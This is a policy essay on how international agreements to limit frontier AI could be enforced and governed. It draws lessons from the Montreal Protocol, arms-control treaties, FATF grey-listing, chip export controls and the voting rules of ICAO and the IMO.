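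American and Soviet scientists once did something similar with nuclear tests. In 1974 their governments signed a treaty limiting the size of underground explosions, but they left it unratified for years, partly because they disagreed about how to measure a blast. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty came into force in 1990 with new rules for checking compliance. American and Chinese engineers could start with one rack of chips running a model that anyone can download. Neither side would have to reveal a secret, and each could try to break the other's monitoring equipment before any agreement relied on it.

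## Giving countries reasons to join and comply

Inspections can show a government that its rival is keeping an agreement, but they don't make the agreement worth joining. In the earlier two-state game, when the chance of disaster was only 2%, a state got a payoff of 3.6 from racing while the other held back, and 3 if both held back. A penalty for racing or a reward for restraint, if worth more than 0.6, would remove the incentive to break away. Governments have tried to create such incentives through trade restrictions, money, shared technology, control over supplies and threats.

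### How often treaties work

In 2022 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the first meta-analysis of treaties' effects, by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues. They went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these studies gave enough detail to combine statistically, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

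Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. Child labour, for instance, tended to increase in countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

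Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed to help. A treaty counted as having enforcement if a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no detectable difference. This suggests that inspections alone may not be enough to make an AI agreement work. Treaties also did better when fewer countries negotiated them. Their effects were largest around the time of signing, much smaller at ratification and absent once they came into force. Poirier suspects that the attention governments get during negotiations changes their behaviour more than the law does, but governments may also sign treaties when they have already decided to change their behaviour.

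Studies may partly overstate the benefits of trade treaties, because countries that join a treaty differ from those that don't in ways researchers can't measure. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, tested how much this distorts research. They took 94 published statistical analyses of subjects that have little to do with trade, such as torture and literacy, and added World Trade Organization membership to each as a variable. Membership appeared to have a statistically significant effect in about 34% of them, over three times as often as expected by chance. A treaty on endangered species also appeared to cut infant mortality by 8.1%.

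This bias usually makes treaties look more effective than they are, because the countries most willing to comply are often the first to join. It therefore can't easily explain why treaties in other fields did so badly. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, suspect that some of the more favourable studies of human rights treaties mistook long-term trends for the treaties' effects. The finding about enforcement is less certain, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. The sample also left out treaties between two countries, such as one the United States and China might sign. Comparing members with non-members can't measure the effect of a treaty that every country has joined, such as the one that protects the ozone layer.

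### How the ozone treaty succeeded

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but most other countries did little.

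Governments adopted a framework convention on protecting the ozone layer in March 1985, before anyone outside a small group of scientists knew how bad the damage was. That May, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. Satellite data confirmed a hole larger than Antarctica.

DuPont, an American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs in the late 1970s. According to Smith (1998), it led the industry's opposition to further controls until 1986, then lobbied for a binding treaty. By then, Dialogue Earth reports, DuPont had identified a leading substitute (in 1976) and patented a way to make it (in 1980). But customers had little reason to pay for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs. In its *DuPont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues* (1986),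 the company complained that neither the market nor regulation provided the necessary incentives, and estimated that with them, alternatives could be on sale in volume in about five years.

A worldwide rule would provide those incentives without giving foreign competitors the old market. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont was pursuing its economic interests as CFCs became less profitable, and that the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation pushed it in the same direction.

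The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 was modest at first. It froze CFC production at 1986 levels, then required a 20% cut by mid-1994 and another 30% by mid-1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. Six months after the agreement, DuPont said new research had convinced it that these limits were not enough, and called for a total phase-out (the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*).

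Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. From 1990, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members. Later they also had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members and importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. As an invented example, suppose staying out saves a country 3 but costs it 10 × s in lost trade, where s is the members' share of the world market. If s is 20%, the country loses 2 and stays out. Once s passes 30%, it does better to join, and each new member raises s for the countries still outside. The protocol could not take effect until countries with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it, so the members' market was large from the start.

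Poorer countries still had to pay for the change. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records that in March 1989 they opposed a faster timetable, citing the cost of substitutes and scientific uncertainty. They already had ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the members also created a fund, initially $160 million over three years, to cover poorer countries' extra costs. In the example above, a grant worth 1 would lower the point at which a country joins from 30% of the market to 20%. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

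The protocol was also easy to tighten. Panels of scientists and engineers report at least every four years on the state of the ozone layer and on which substitutes work. Members can then "adjust" the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and these adjustments bind all members without further ratification. Adjustments agreed in Copenhagen in November 1992 took effect ten months later, according to guidelines republished by zakonpravo.kz. In 1987, rich countries agreed to halve CFCs by 1999, and by 1992 they had agreed to end them by 1996. According to Falkner (2005), the original agreement was only a partial solution, and later revisions made it effective with a lot of help from the firms that used CFCs in their products.

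Every country has now joined the Montreal Protocol. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the ozone hole appeared. If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic and 2040 over most of the world. The hole's size still varies with the weather, and in 2026 an unusually strong polar vortex made it the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. But a NASA scientist quoted by NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, estimates that it could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals had stayed at their peak.

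Monitoring the atmosphere has also exposed cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although no country admitted making it. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell. This safeguard may not last. The World Meteorological Organization has warned that its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

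AI negotiators could copy the fund, the panels and the adjustment procedure. They could also copy the trade limits, because few countries can make AI chips. But some of the conditions that made these tools work are missing. The stations in South Korea and Japan could measure CFC-11 from another country, but no instrument can measure illegal AI training from abroad. Cheating on AI might also give a country a decisive military lead, whereas cheating on CFCs gained it only some cheap foam. And ozone loss was gradual enough for governments to start with a weak rule and correct it over five years.

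AI also has no equivalent of DuPont, a market leader that could earn more by selling something safer. Nvidia comes closest. If a treaty required chips with secure monitoring features, data centres might have to replace millions of old ones, and Nvidia would be well placed to supply them. But a treaty that capped the number of chips would cost Nvidia far more than it gained, so negotiators could expect its support only for rules about how people use chips.

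### Access to markets

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989 to fight money laundering, pressures countries to meet its standards without relying on a treaty. Microsoft's collection groups it with the IAEA as a body that defines standards and helps countries apply them consistently. Officials from other countries review each government's laws and how well those laws work. A country with serious weaknesses goes on a public "grey list" while it fixes them, and a few countries, including North Korea and Iran, are on a "black list".

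Banks do most of the enforcing. They question payments from a grey-listed country more closely, charge more, or stop doing business there. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Turkey tightened its rules and came off the list in 2024, after almost three years.

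The FATF is better at changing laws than at stopping crime, since a government can pass every law the FATF asks for and prosecute hardly anyone. It is also harder on small economies. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States the lowest possible mark on company ownership because people could hide who owned a company. The FATF did not put the country on its grey list, and banks could hardly have stopped dealing in dollars if it had.

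*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, sets out a certification scheme that would put similar pressure on countries that fail to regulate their AI developers properly. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and would not sell those countries AI chips.

Aviation authorities already work in roughly this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration judges whether a foreign government supervises its airlines properly, without inspecting every airline itself. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones. Mexico changed its law and regained the top rating in September 2023.

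Customs officers would struggle to enforce the import ban. Within a few years almost every product may involve some AI, and officers can't tell by inspecting a shirt which model planned its delivery. The ban on selling chips is much more practical, because sellers already need export licences for the best ones. Neither ban would put much pressure on a country that makes its own chips and has a huge domestic market. The plan also leaves out military AI, as its title suggests, so a certified country could still secretly race to develop AI for its military.

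### Sharing the benefits

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that agreed to give up nuclear weapons got a right to peaceful nuclear technology, help from countries that had it, and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament in good faith. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine have them.

The bargain deserves only some of the credit, because American and Soviet protection also persuaded many allies that they didn't need a bomb. The nuclear powers have kept their side of the bargain poorly. The world has far fewer warheads than in the 1980s, but all the nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian ones expired in February 2026. In 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology agreed to trade with India, which had tested bombs and never joined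 the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members that had given up weapons to qualify for such trade could reasonably question what they had gained by doing so.

Sharing nuclear technology carried a risk too. Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. The help trained engineers and gave countries knowledge that inspectors could not take away.

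The most recent proposal for sharing AI's benefits came from a meeting in Bridgetown in November. According to Xinhua, participants suggested that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries "a basic level of computing power" through regional pools of AI chips. At 2025 prices, a pool of 10,000 H100s would cost roughly $310 million before buildings and electricity. That is much less than frontier developers spend, and the pool would greatly help universities and hospitals that now have almost no computing power.

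The pools described so far are aid that countries could use without promising anything in return. Making access depend on incident reporting and inspections would give countries a reason to join. The pools would need inspections anyway, because at the rate in the earlier example, 10,000 H100s could train a model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month.

Donors would probably prefer to offer access over the internet, since they could withdraw it from a country that broke the rules. Many recipients would want chips on their own soil so that donors couldn't cut them off. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the summit that every country should be able to build and use AI on its own terms. A jointly managed pool of chips in a neighbouring country might be an acceptable compromise, because no single donor could switch it off overnight and any recipient that seized it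 would anger its neighbours.

### Control over chips

Maas and Villalobos note in *International AI Institutions* that one country can affect AI development everywhere by restricting exports at a bottleneck in the chip supply chain. The United States began doing this on a large scale in October 2022, when it barred sales of the best AI chips to China. The Netherlands and Japan later restricted exports of the machines used to make them. The controls took effect without a treaty or China's consent and have probably contributed to Chinese companies' small share of the world's AI compute.

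US export controls on chips also gave China strong reasons to find ways round them. Nvidia soon designed slower chips that it could legally sell there. The United States banned those as well in October 2023, but DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them the following year. The Chinese government spent heavily on domestic chipmakers and restricted exports that other countries depended on. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export several rare-earth metals that foreign factories need for magnets, and carmakers abroad ran short within weeks.

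An older case suggests how such controls can become less effective. In 1999 the United States put commercial satellites under the same strict export rules as weapons, largely because of worries about China. A European manufacturer responded by selling satellites that it said contained no restricted American parts, and Chinese rockets launched them. Congress relaxed the rules in 2013, after American firms had lost business for years. The most advanced chips are much harder to replace than satellite parts, so chip controls may work for longer, but each year they remain in place gives the countries denied chips more reason to develop replacements.

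So far the United States has used its chips to stay ahead, and China has no reason to accept limits without getting something in return. An offer to sell chips to monitored data centres would give it a reason. The order of the exchange would matter, as it did in the nuclear talks of 1946. If the United States delivered a million chips first, China could keep them and expel the inspectors. If China opened its data centres first, the United States could learn where they were and never send the chips.

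Small steps would limit what either side could lose. The United States might supply 20,000 chips to one site that inspectors already monitor, then more after six months without a violation. American opponents would object that even monitored chips free China's other chips for military work. They would be right unless inspections covered the other chips too, so the first deliveries would have to be small enough to make little military difference.

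### Threats

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. The paper argues that countries will restrain each other by force. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, then move to cyberattacks on data centres and power stations, and finally to missile strikes. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

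They believe the great powers are already in this position, because a data centre is large, fragile and hard to hide. They want governments to make the position more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside. If they are right, no state can win by racing alone, and each government gives up much less by joining an agreement.

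Critics replied within weeks. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, doubted that a government could track a rival's progress well enough to know when to act, or that it could do lasting damage. Developers can keep copies of a model in several places and resume training elsewhere. Analysts at RAND, an American research institute, worried about escalation and doubted that the comparison with nuclear deterrence held. Mutual assured destruction relies on the threat of retaliation after an unmistakable attack, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on striking first, based on a guess about what a computer program will soon be able to do.

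A closer historical parallel is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret and much more determined weapons programme. Bombing a data centre could likewise push a government to hide the next one, at a time when better algorithms are making small sites more useful.

Sabotage would also make accidents more dangerous, because a government that expected attacks on its AI laboratories would be even quicker to mistake a runaway foreign AI agent for an attack. Defenders of the idea can answer that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a paper about it, so it is better to discuss the limits openly. That is a good reason for the two governments to talk, but it doesn't make the threat of sabotage a reliable substitute for an agreement.

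### What would persuade three countries

An incentive that is decisive for one country can be trivial for another because countries play different roles in AI development. The United States is the leading AI developer, the Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, and Kenya has neither frontier models nor a place in the chip supply chain.

| | United States | Netherlands | Kenya |
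|---|---|---|---|
| **Market access** | Few countries could afford to shut out American AI | Sells to both great powers and fears losing either | Could lose chips and cloud services if uncertified |
| **Shared benefits** | Would mostly pay for them | Can buy what it needs | A strong reason to join |
| **Chip supply** | Designs the best chips, but allies make them | Has a monopoly on one essential machine | Depends on foreign sellers |
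| **Threats** | Chinese sabotage, at the risk of war | Trade retaliation | Little to attack |

The United States is the hardest country to persuade. If its government believes that winning the race would be worth 10, and puts the chance of disaster at 2%, it expects 9.6 from racing alone. An incentive would have to be worth more than 6.6 to make restraint the better choice, and no trade penalty is likely to come close. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply its chips and could in theory threaten to stop, but they all rely on American military protection.

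American policy is therefore more likely to change because the government revises its own estimates. If it put the chance of disaster at 40%, racing alone would be worth only 2, less than the 3 it would get if both countries held back. China could help by offering a secure supply of rare earths and inspections of its largest data centres, which would make its restraint believable. Neither offer would be worth 6.6, but they could persuade a president who was already worried to hold back.

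The Netherlands has more influence than its size suggests, because no country can build new factories for the most advanced chips without ASML's machines. The Dutch government could stop ASML from servicing machines in countries that reject chip tracking. But ASML made more than a third of its sales in China in 2024, and its machines contain American components, so China and the United States can each punish the Dutch for siding with the other. China retaliated in October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. It blocked exports from the company's factory in China, and European carmakers soon warned of shortages. The Dutch would be much safer acting with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, under an agreement to share the cost of lost sales. An AI fund could compensate suppliers, much as the ozone fund paid countries that had to buy substitutes.

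Kenya can't afford to train a frontier model, so it would give up almost nothing by accepting limits on frontier training, and a modest offer might be enough to persuade it. A share in a regional chip pool, early warnings of incidents and help with securing its computer systems would all be worth more to it than the freedom to train such a model. Its government has already signed the Finland–Norway Call.

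Other countries would also have good reason to want Kenya to join. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, announced plans for a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre there. If an agreement restricted training in the United States and China, developers would look for countries with cheap electricity and no inspectors, much as shipowners register vessels where the rules are lax. A rule that members sell AI chips only to certified countries would prevent this before anyone had built much in those places.

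## Making decisions fast enough and limiting the institution's power

Countries that join an AI agreement will have to keep changing it. Better algorithms steadily weaken any compute threshold, and new models bring dangers the rules don't cover. If changes take years, the rules will cover models that people have stopped using. But members have reason to fear an agency that can rewrite its rules in a week, because it would control a technology that may decide which countries dominate. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos leave open how such a body should vote and how it should update its mandate.

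### How long treaties take

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6.2 in November 2026 (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). It released at least four numbered versions in between, or about one every three months. Some were modest updates, but the large steps are coming faster too. GPT-5 arrived 29 months after GPT-4, and GPT-6 followed at most about 15 months later.

The table starts from the first serious proposal for each treaty, and identifying that proposal is partly a matter of judgement. The last column shows how many versions a company would release before the treaty came into force if it released one every three months.

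| Treaty | Proposed | Adopted | In force | First amendment in force | Model versions before entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chicago Convention on aviation** | September 1944 | December 1944 | April 1947 | December 1956 | 10 |
| **Convention founding the maritime organisation** | October 1946 | March 1948 | March 1958 | October 1967 | 45 |
| **IAEA statute** | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | January 1963 | 14 |
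| **Non-Proliferation Treaty** | October 1958 | June 1968 | March 1970 | Never | 45 |
| **Montreal Protocol** | March 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 | August 1992 | 15 |

Negotiating a treaty is often quicker than getting it ratified. Delegates wrote the Chicago Convention in about five weeks, but it took another 28 months for enough governments to ratify it.

Ratification can delay even routine amendments for a decade. In October 2016, members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) signed an amendment to expand its governing council from 36 seats to 40. The amendment needed 128 ratifications, and ICAO announced in June 2026 that Ecuador had supplied the 128th. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has the same difficulty. The United Nations' *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization* shows that a November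 1993 amendment enlarging the IMO's council took nine years to come into force. Another, which gave one of its committees a firmer legal status, took 17 years. Most governments probably had no objection to these changes but had more urgent things to do.

The draft treaty for a halt to AI development provides for a conference every three years, or once every 12 model versions. Scher and colleagues concede that this may be too infrequent. They also mention the option of leaving the existing treaty unchanged and negotiating new ones alongside it, as governments have done with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which they have never formally amended.

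### Rules that take effect unless governments object

Shipping regulators ran into this problem in the 1960s. Governments adopted amendments to their 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but each needed two-thirds of the members to accept it. None of the six got enough acceptances, according to IMO's *Conventions*.

When governments replaced the convention in 1974, they adopted a rule called tacit acceptance. A technical change now takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the members object, or the objecting members together own at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. Governments that don't mind a change no longer have to do anything, and changes generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

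ICAO goes further and lets its council set the rules. Its technical standards are in annexes to the Chicago Convention, so changing them doesn't require a new treaty. A panel of experts drafts a standard, a technical commission reviews it, and the council adopts it by a two-thirds vote. Governments then have three months to register disapproval. Unless a majority do, the standard takes effect about four months after the vote, as Microsoft's collection describes. A government that can't or won't comply may file a "difference", a public notice of how its rules differ from the standard.

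Most of the delay comes before the vote. ICAO says a standard typically takes about two years to go from first proposal to adoption. Rushing has drawbacks too, because some governments already miss the council's deadlines for putting new standards into practice. A working paper for ICAO's Assembly argues that the timelines "must be achievable, or risk undermining the value of the Standards".

Weapons treaties can also be updated through annexes. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the Chemical Weapons Convention did not list by name. Members agreed to add Novichoks to the convention's annex in November 2019. The change did not need ratification, but it still took effect only in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

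### When a technical rule becomes expensive

Tacit acceptance has worked for decades on subjects like lifeboats. In 2025 the IMO tried to use it for a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. Members approved the plan, called the Net-Zero Framework, in April and were due to adopt it in October. If adopted, it would have entered into force by tacit acceptance in late 2027, according to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) by BIMCO, a shipping industry association.

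The US government rejected the plan as a "global carbon tax on Americans levied by an unaccountable UN organisation". According to Riviera, the United States and Saudi Arabia also criticised the procedure at the October meeting and wanted explicit acceptance, under which governments would have to opt in. BIMCO thinks this would have delayed the rules well beyond 2027, if they took effect at all. Members never voted on the question because they first voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to adjourn for a year (GTR, *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal “fading” after talks postponed*).

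After the year's delay, talks in London ended on 4 December 2026 without a vote on the framework. Members instead agreed on the outline of a new text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes as weaker. The rules would now take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that a divided membership would find it harder to write the guidelines and carry out the rules, as Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*. That is a fair concern for any rule that governments have to enforce themselves. But the decision also shows that tacit acceptance speeds up changes that few people oppose and helps much less with contested ones.

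A limit on AI training would be more like the carbon price than a rule about lifeboats, because opponents would try to change the procedure as soon as they expected to lose under it. An AI treaty should therefore state from the start which numbers the council may change by tacit acceptance, and by how much.

### Meetings that start automatically

An agency also loses time if somebody has to persuade governments to meet. The Finland–Norway Call proposes that governments explore an institution that would convene them when a model crossed a capability threshold.

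Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency in 1974, after an Arab oil embargo had caught them unprepared. Under its founding agreement, if the agency's staff report a 7% shortage in oil supplies, officials meet within days. Members must then cut consumption and share oil, without first voting to approve this, unless a special majority votes against it. In practice, governments have usually preferred to release oil from their reserves by a separate decision, as in 1991 and 2022, which suggests they don't like being committed in advance.

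For AI, the trigger might be a test showing that a new model can help an expert design a dangerous pathogen. The agency's staff would check the result within a week, the council would meet within 48 hours, and the developer would have to keep the model in a secure facility in the meantime. But dangerous abilities are much harder to measure than oil shortages. A developer could avoid a meeting by testing its model half-heartedly, so reports of serious incidents should trigger meetings as well.

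The threshold would also have to be high. If ten developers each released four models a year and one model in ten crossed the threshold, the council would hold four emergency meetings a year, which seems manageable. If half the models crossed it, the council would hold 20, and ministers would soon start sending deputies instead of attending themselves.

### One threshold under three procedures

Suppose an AI agreement requires monitoring of training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and experts want to lower the threshold because developers now need less compute to build equally capable models. The experts start drafting the change in January 2027 and take six months, a quarter of the time ICAO usually needs. Members meet in July.

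Under consensus, the new threshold could apply after three months' notice, but only if every government agrees. A single government that holds out until the next annual meeting delays it by another year.

With two-thirds voting, the members can outvote the holdout in July. But if the change then needs ratification, they might wait 26 months, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did for its first amendment, or 116 months, as ICAO's members did for four extra seats.

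Tacit acceptance also starts with a two-thirds vote in July. Unless enough governments object, the change then takes effect after four months under aviation's rules or, according to BIMCO, after at least 16 months under shipping's pollution rules.

The last column assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues use.

| Procedure | New threshold applies | Months since drafting began | Fall in compute needed meanwhile |
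|---|---|---|---|
| **Consensus, nobody objects** | October 2027 | 9 | 2.3-fold |
| **Consensus, one government holds out for a year** | October 2028 | 21 | 6.8-fold |
| **Two-thirds vote and ratification, ozone pace** | September 2029 | 32 | 19-fold |
| **Two-thirds vote and ratification, ICAO pace** | March 2037 | 122 | About 70,000-fold |
| **Tacit acceptance, aviation** | November 2027 | 10 | 2.5-fold |
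| **Tacit acceptance, shipping** | November 2028 | 22 | 7.5-fold |

Consensus is the fastest procedure when everyone agrees, but one stubborn government can make it last for ever. Tacit acceptance is nearly as fast and has a fixed end date, provided the objectors stay below the limit. (Nobody should take the 70,000 seriously as a forecast, because the trend is unlikely to last ten years.)

Even the quickest procedure sets a threshold that is already out of date. Members could avoid most of these votes by writing scheduled reductions into the treaty. A threshold that fell by a quarter every three months would fall by about two-thirds in a year, which roughly matches the estimate, and the council would vote only when it wanted to stop or change the decline. If algorithms improved more slowly than expected, the rule would burden harmless developers until the council acted. Scher and colleagues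 worry more about thresholds that are too loose, so their draft lets the executive council loosen one only by consensus.

### When members block each other

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty review it every five years and by custom agree on the result by consensus. The last three reviews failed to reach one. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to passages about the Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying. In May 2026 the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused it. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, saw there was no consensus and never put the text to the members.

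The search for consensus had already weakened that text. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear powers, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. Negotiators also dropped a passage on keeping nuclear weapons under human control, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

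The treaty's obligations still apply and inspections continue, but members last agreed on a full review in 2010 and will not hold another conference until 2031. If an AI agreement went 21 years without an agreed update, it would be useless long before the end of that period.

The Security Council can act within days, but any permanent member can stop it. In 2015 the Council created a team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In October 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack. By the end of November Russia had vetoed several attempts to renew the team's mandate, and the team closed. In March 2024 Russia also vetoed renewing the mandate of the experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea.

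Defenders of the veto can reply that the great powers would not have joined the UN without it, as the Soviet Union's refusal to give it up in the atomic talks of 1946 suggests. The great powers may also refuse to join an AI agency without a veto. But governments got around Russia's veto on Syria in June 2018 by using the Chemical Weapons Convention, where Russia had a vote but no veto. Its members voted 82 to 24 to let the convention's own inspectorate identify those responsible for chemical attacks.

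### Keeping a strong agency in check

An agency that can outvote governments and stop training runs solves the problem of delay, but its power creates other problems. Many people who want limits on AI would not want to live under an institution that nobody could overrule.

National governments object that a foreign council could bind their citizens without their parliaments' consent. The strongest protection is a right to leave. START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, let either side withdraw with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls START perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement on AI. A right to withdraw doesn't slow decisions, but it weakens the agreement, because a member could use the six months to prepare a secret training run and start it the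 day the treaty stops applying. Inspections should therefore continue during the notice period, so that other members can see what the departing member is preparing.

Treaties can also expire. START was to last 15 years, with a possible five-year extension. An expiry date reassures governments that a mistake won't be permanent, but negotiators have to spend time extending or replacing the treaty, and sometimes it lapses without a successor, as the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads did in February 2026. Expiry is particularly dangerous when one government can veto renewal. Russia could not have closed the Syrian investigation by itself if the team's mandate had been permanent, or if a majority could have renewed it.

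The second objection concerns power over the technology itself. An agency that decides who may train frontier AI could favour the companies of a few members, or help one government get so far ahead that nobody could restrain it. The risk is greatest if the agency also builds AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* therefore aims to stop the leading country from sliding into dictatorship, and to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. ("AGI" means AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.)

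Courts can check such power, but slowly. In 2017 Qatar complained to ICAO's council that four neighbours had closed their airspace to its planes. The neighbours denied that the council could hear the case and appealed to the International Court of Justice, which rejected their appeal in July 2020. The countries settled the dispute politically six months later, before the council had ruled on its substance. A developer that waited that long would fall 13 versions behind at OpenAI's recent rate of releases.

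The Chicago Convention contains a partial solution. If the council finds that an airline is breaking the rules, the finding normally stays in force during an appeal, while most of the council's other decisions are suspended. An AI agency's orders to stop a dangerous training run could also stay in force during an appeal, and the court could have, say, 60 days to rule. The convention also bars council members from voting on disputes to which they are parties, which causes no delay.

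Requiring the agency to publish its reasons would make an appeal more meaningful. For years the Security Council froze the assets of suspected terrorists without telling them why. It began publishing short summaries of its reasons in 2008. That September the European Union's highest court struck down the EU's freeze on a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, because he had been unable to defend himself. In December 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson's office to review such cases. Writing reasons might take an AI agency days or weeks, partly because it would have to leave out details that could help someone build a weapon. In an emergency the agency could act first and publish its reasons afterwards.

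The third objection comes from small states that would live with the consequences of AI but have no say over it. Forethought's proposal is modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The proposal would distribute votes by investment. This would attract the countries that pay, but a country that could not afford 1% of the investment would have no seat on the board.

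One country, one vote would have the opposite problem. A double majority is a compromise. Since 1990, when members of the Montreal Protocol vote on changing its limits, a change has needed the support of two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Either group can therefore block a change, which could lengthen the bargaining, but members still tightened the limits in 1992, 1995 and 1997.

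An AI agreement could require any change to be approved by a majority of countries and by members that together own half of the world's compute. American companies own well over half, so the United States could block any change but would need many other countries to pass one. Capping each member's share of the compute vote at 40%, as Intelsat eventually did with its votes, would let the other members overrule the United States, which would then probably stay out. Small states would have to accept some form of American veto, at least for now, and could ask for something in return, such as the right to call an emergency meeting.

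Having a vote does not guarantee influence. The island states had votes in the shipping talks, but a weaker text still replaced the framework they wanted. Tuvalu's foreign minister, Simon Kofe, told reporters that the states were willing to "bring the fight elsewhere", for example to the International Court of Justice.

An agency could start with only some of its powers. A small council could be authorised to pause one training run within days, for at most 90 days unless a double majority of all members renewed the order. A mistaken pause would then set a developer back by about one model version. Members could change thresholds by tacit acceptance, within limits fixed in the treaty, but any new power for the agency would still need ratification. Ratification would be slow, as it was for ICAO's four extra seats, but in this case the delay would protect the members.
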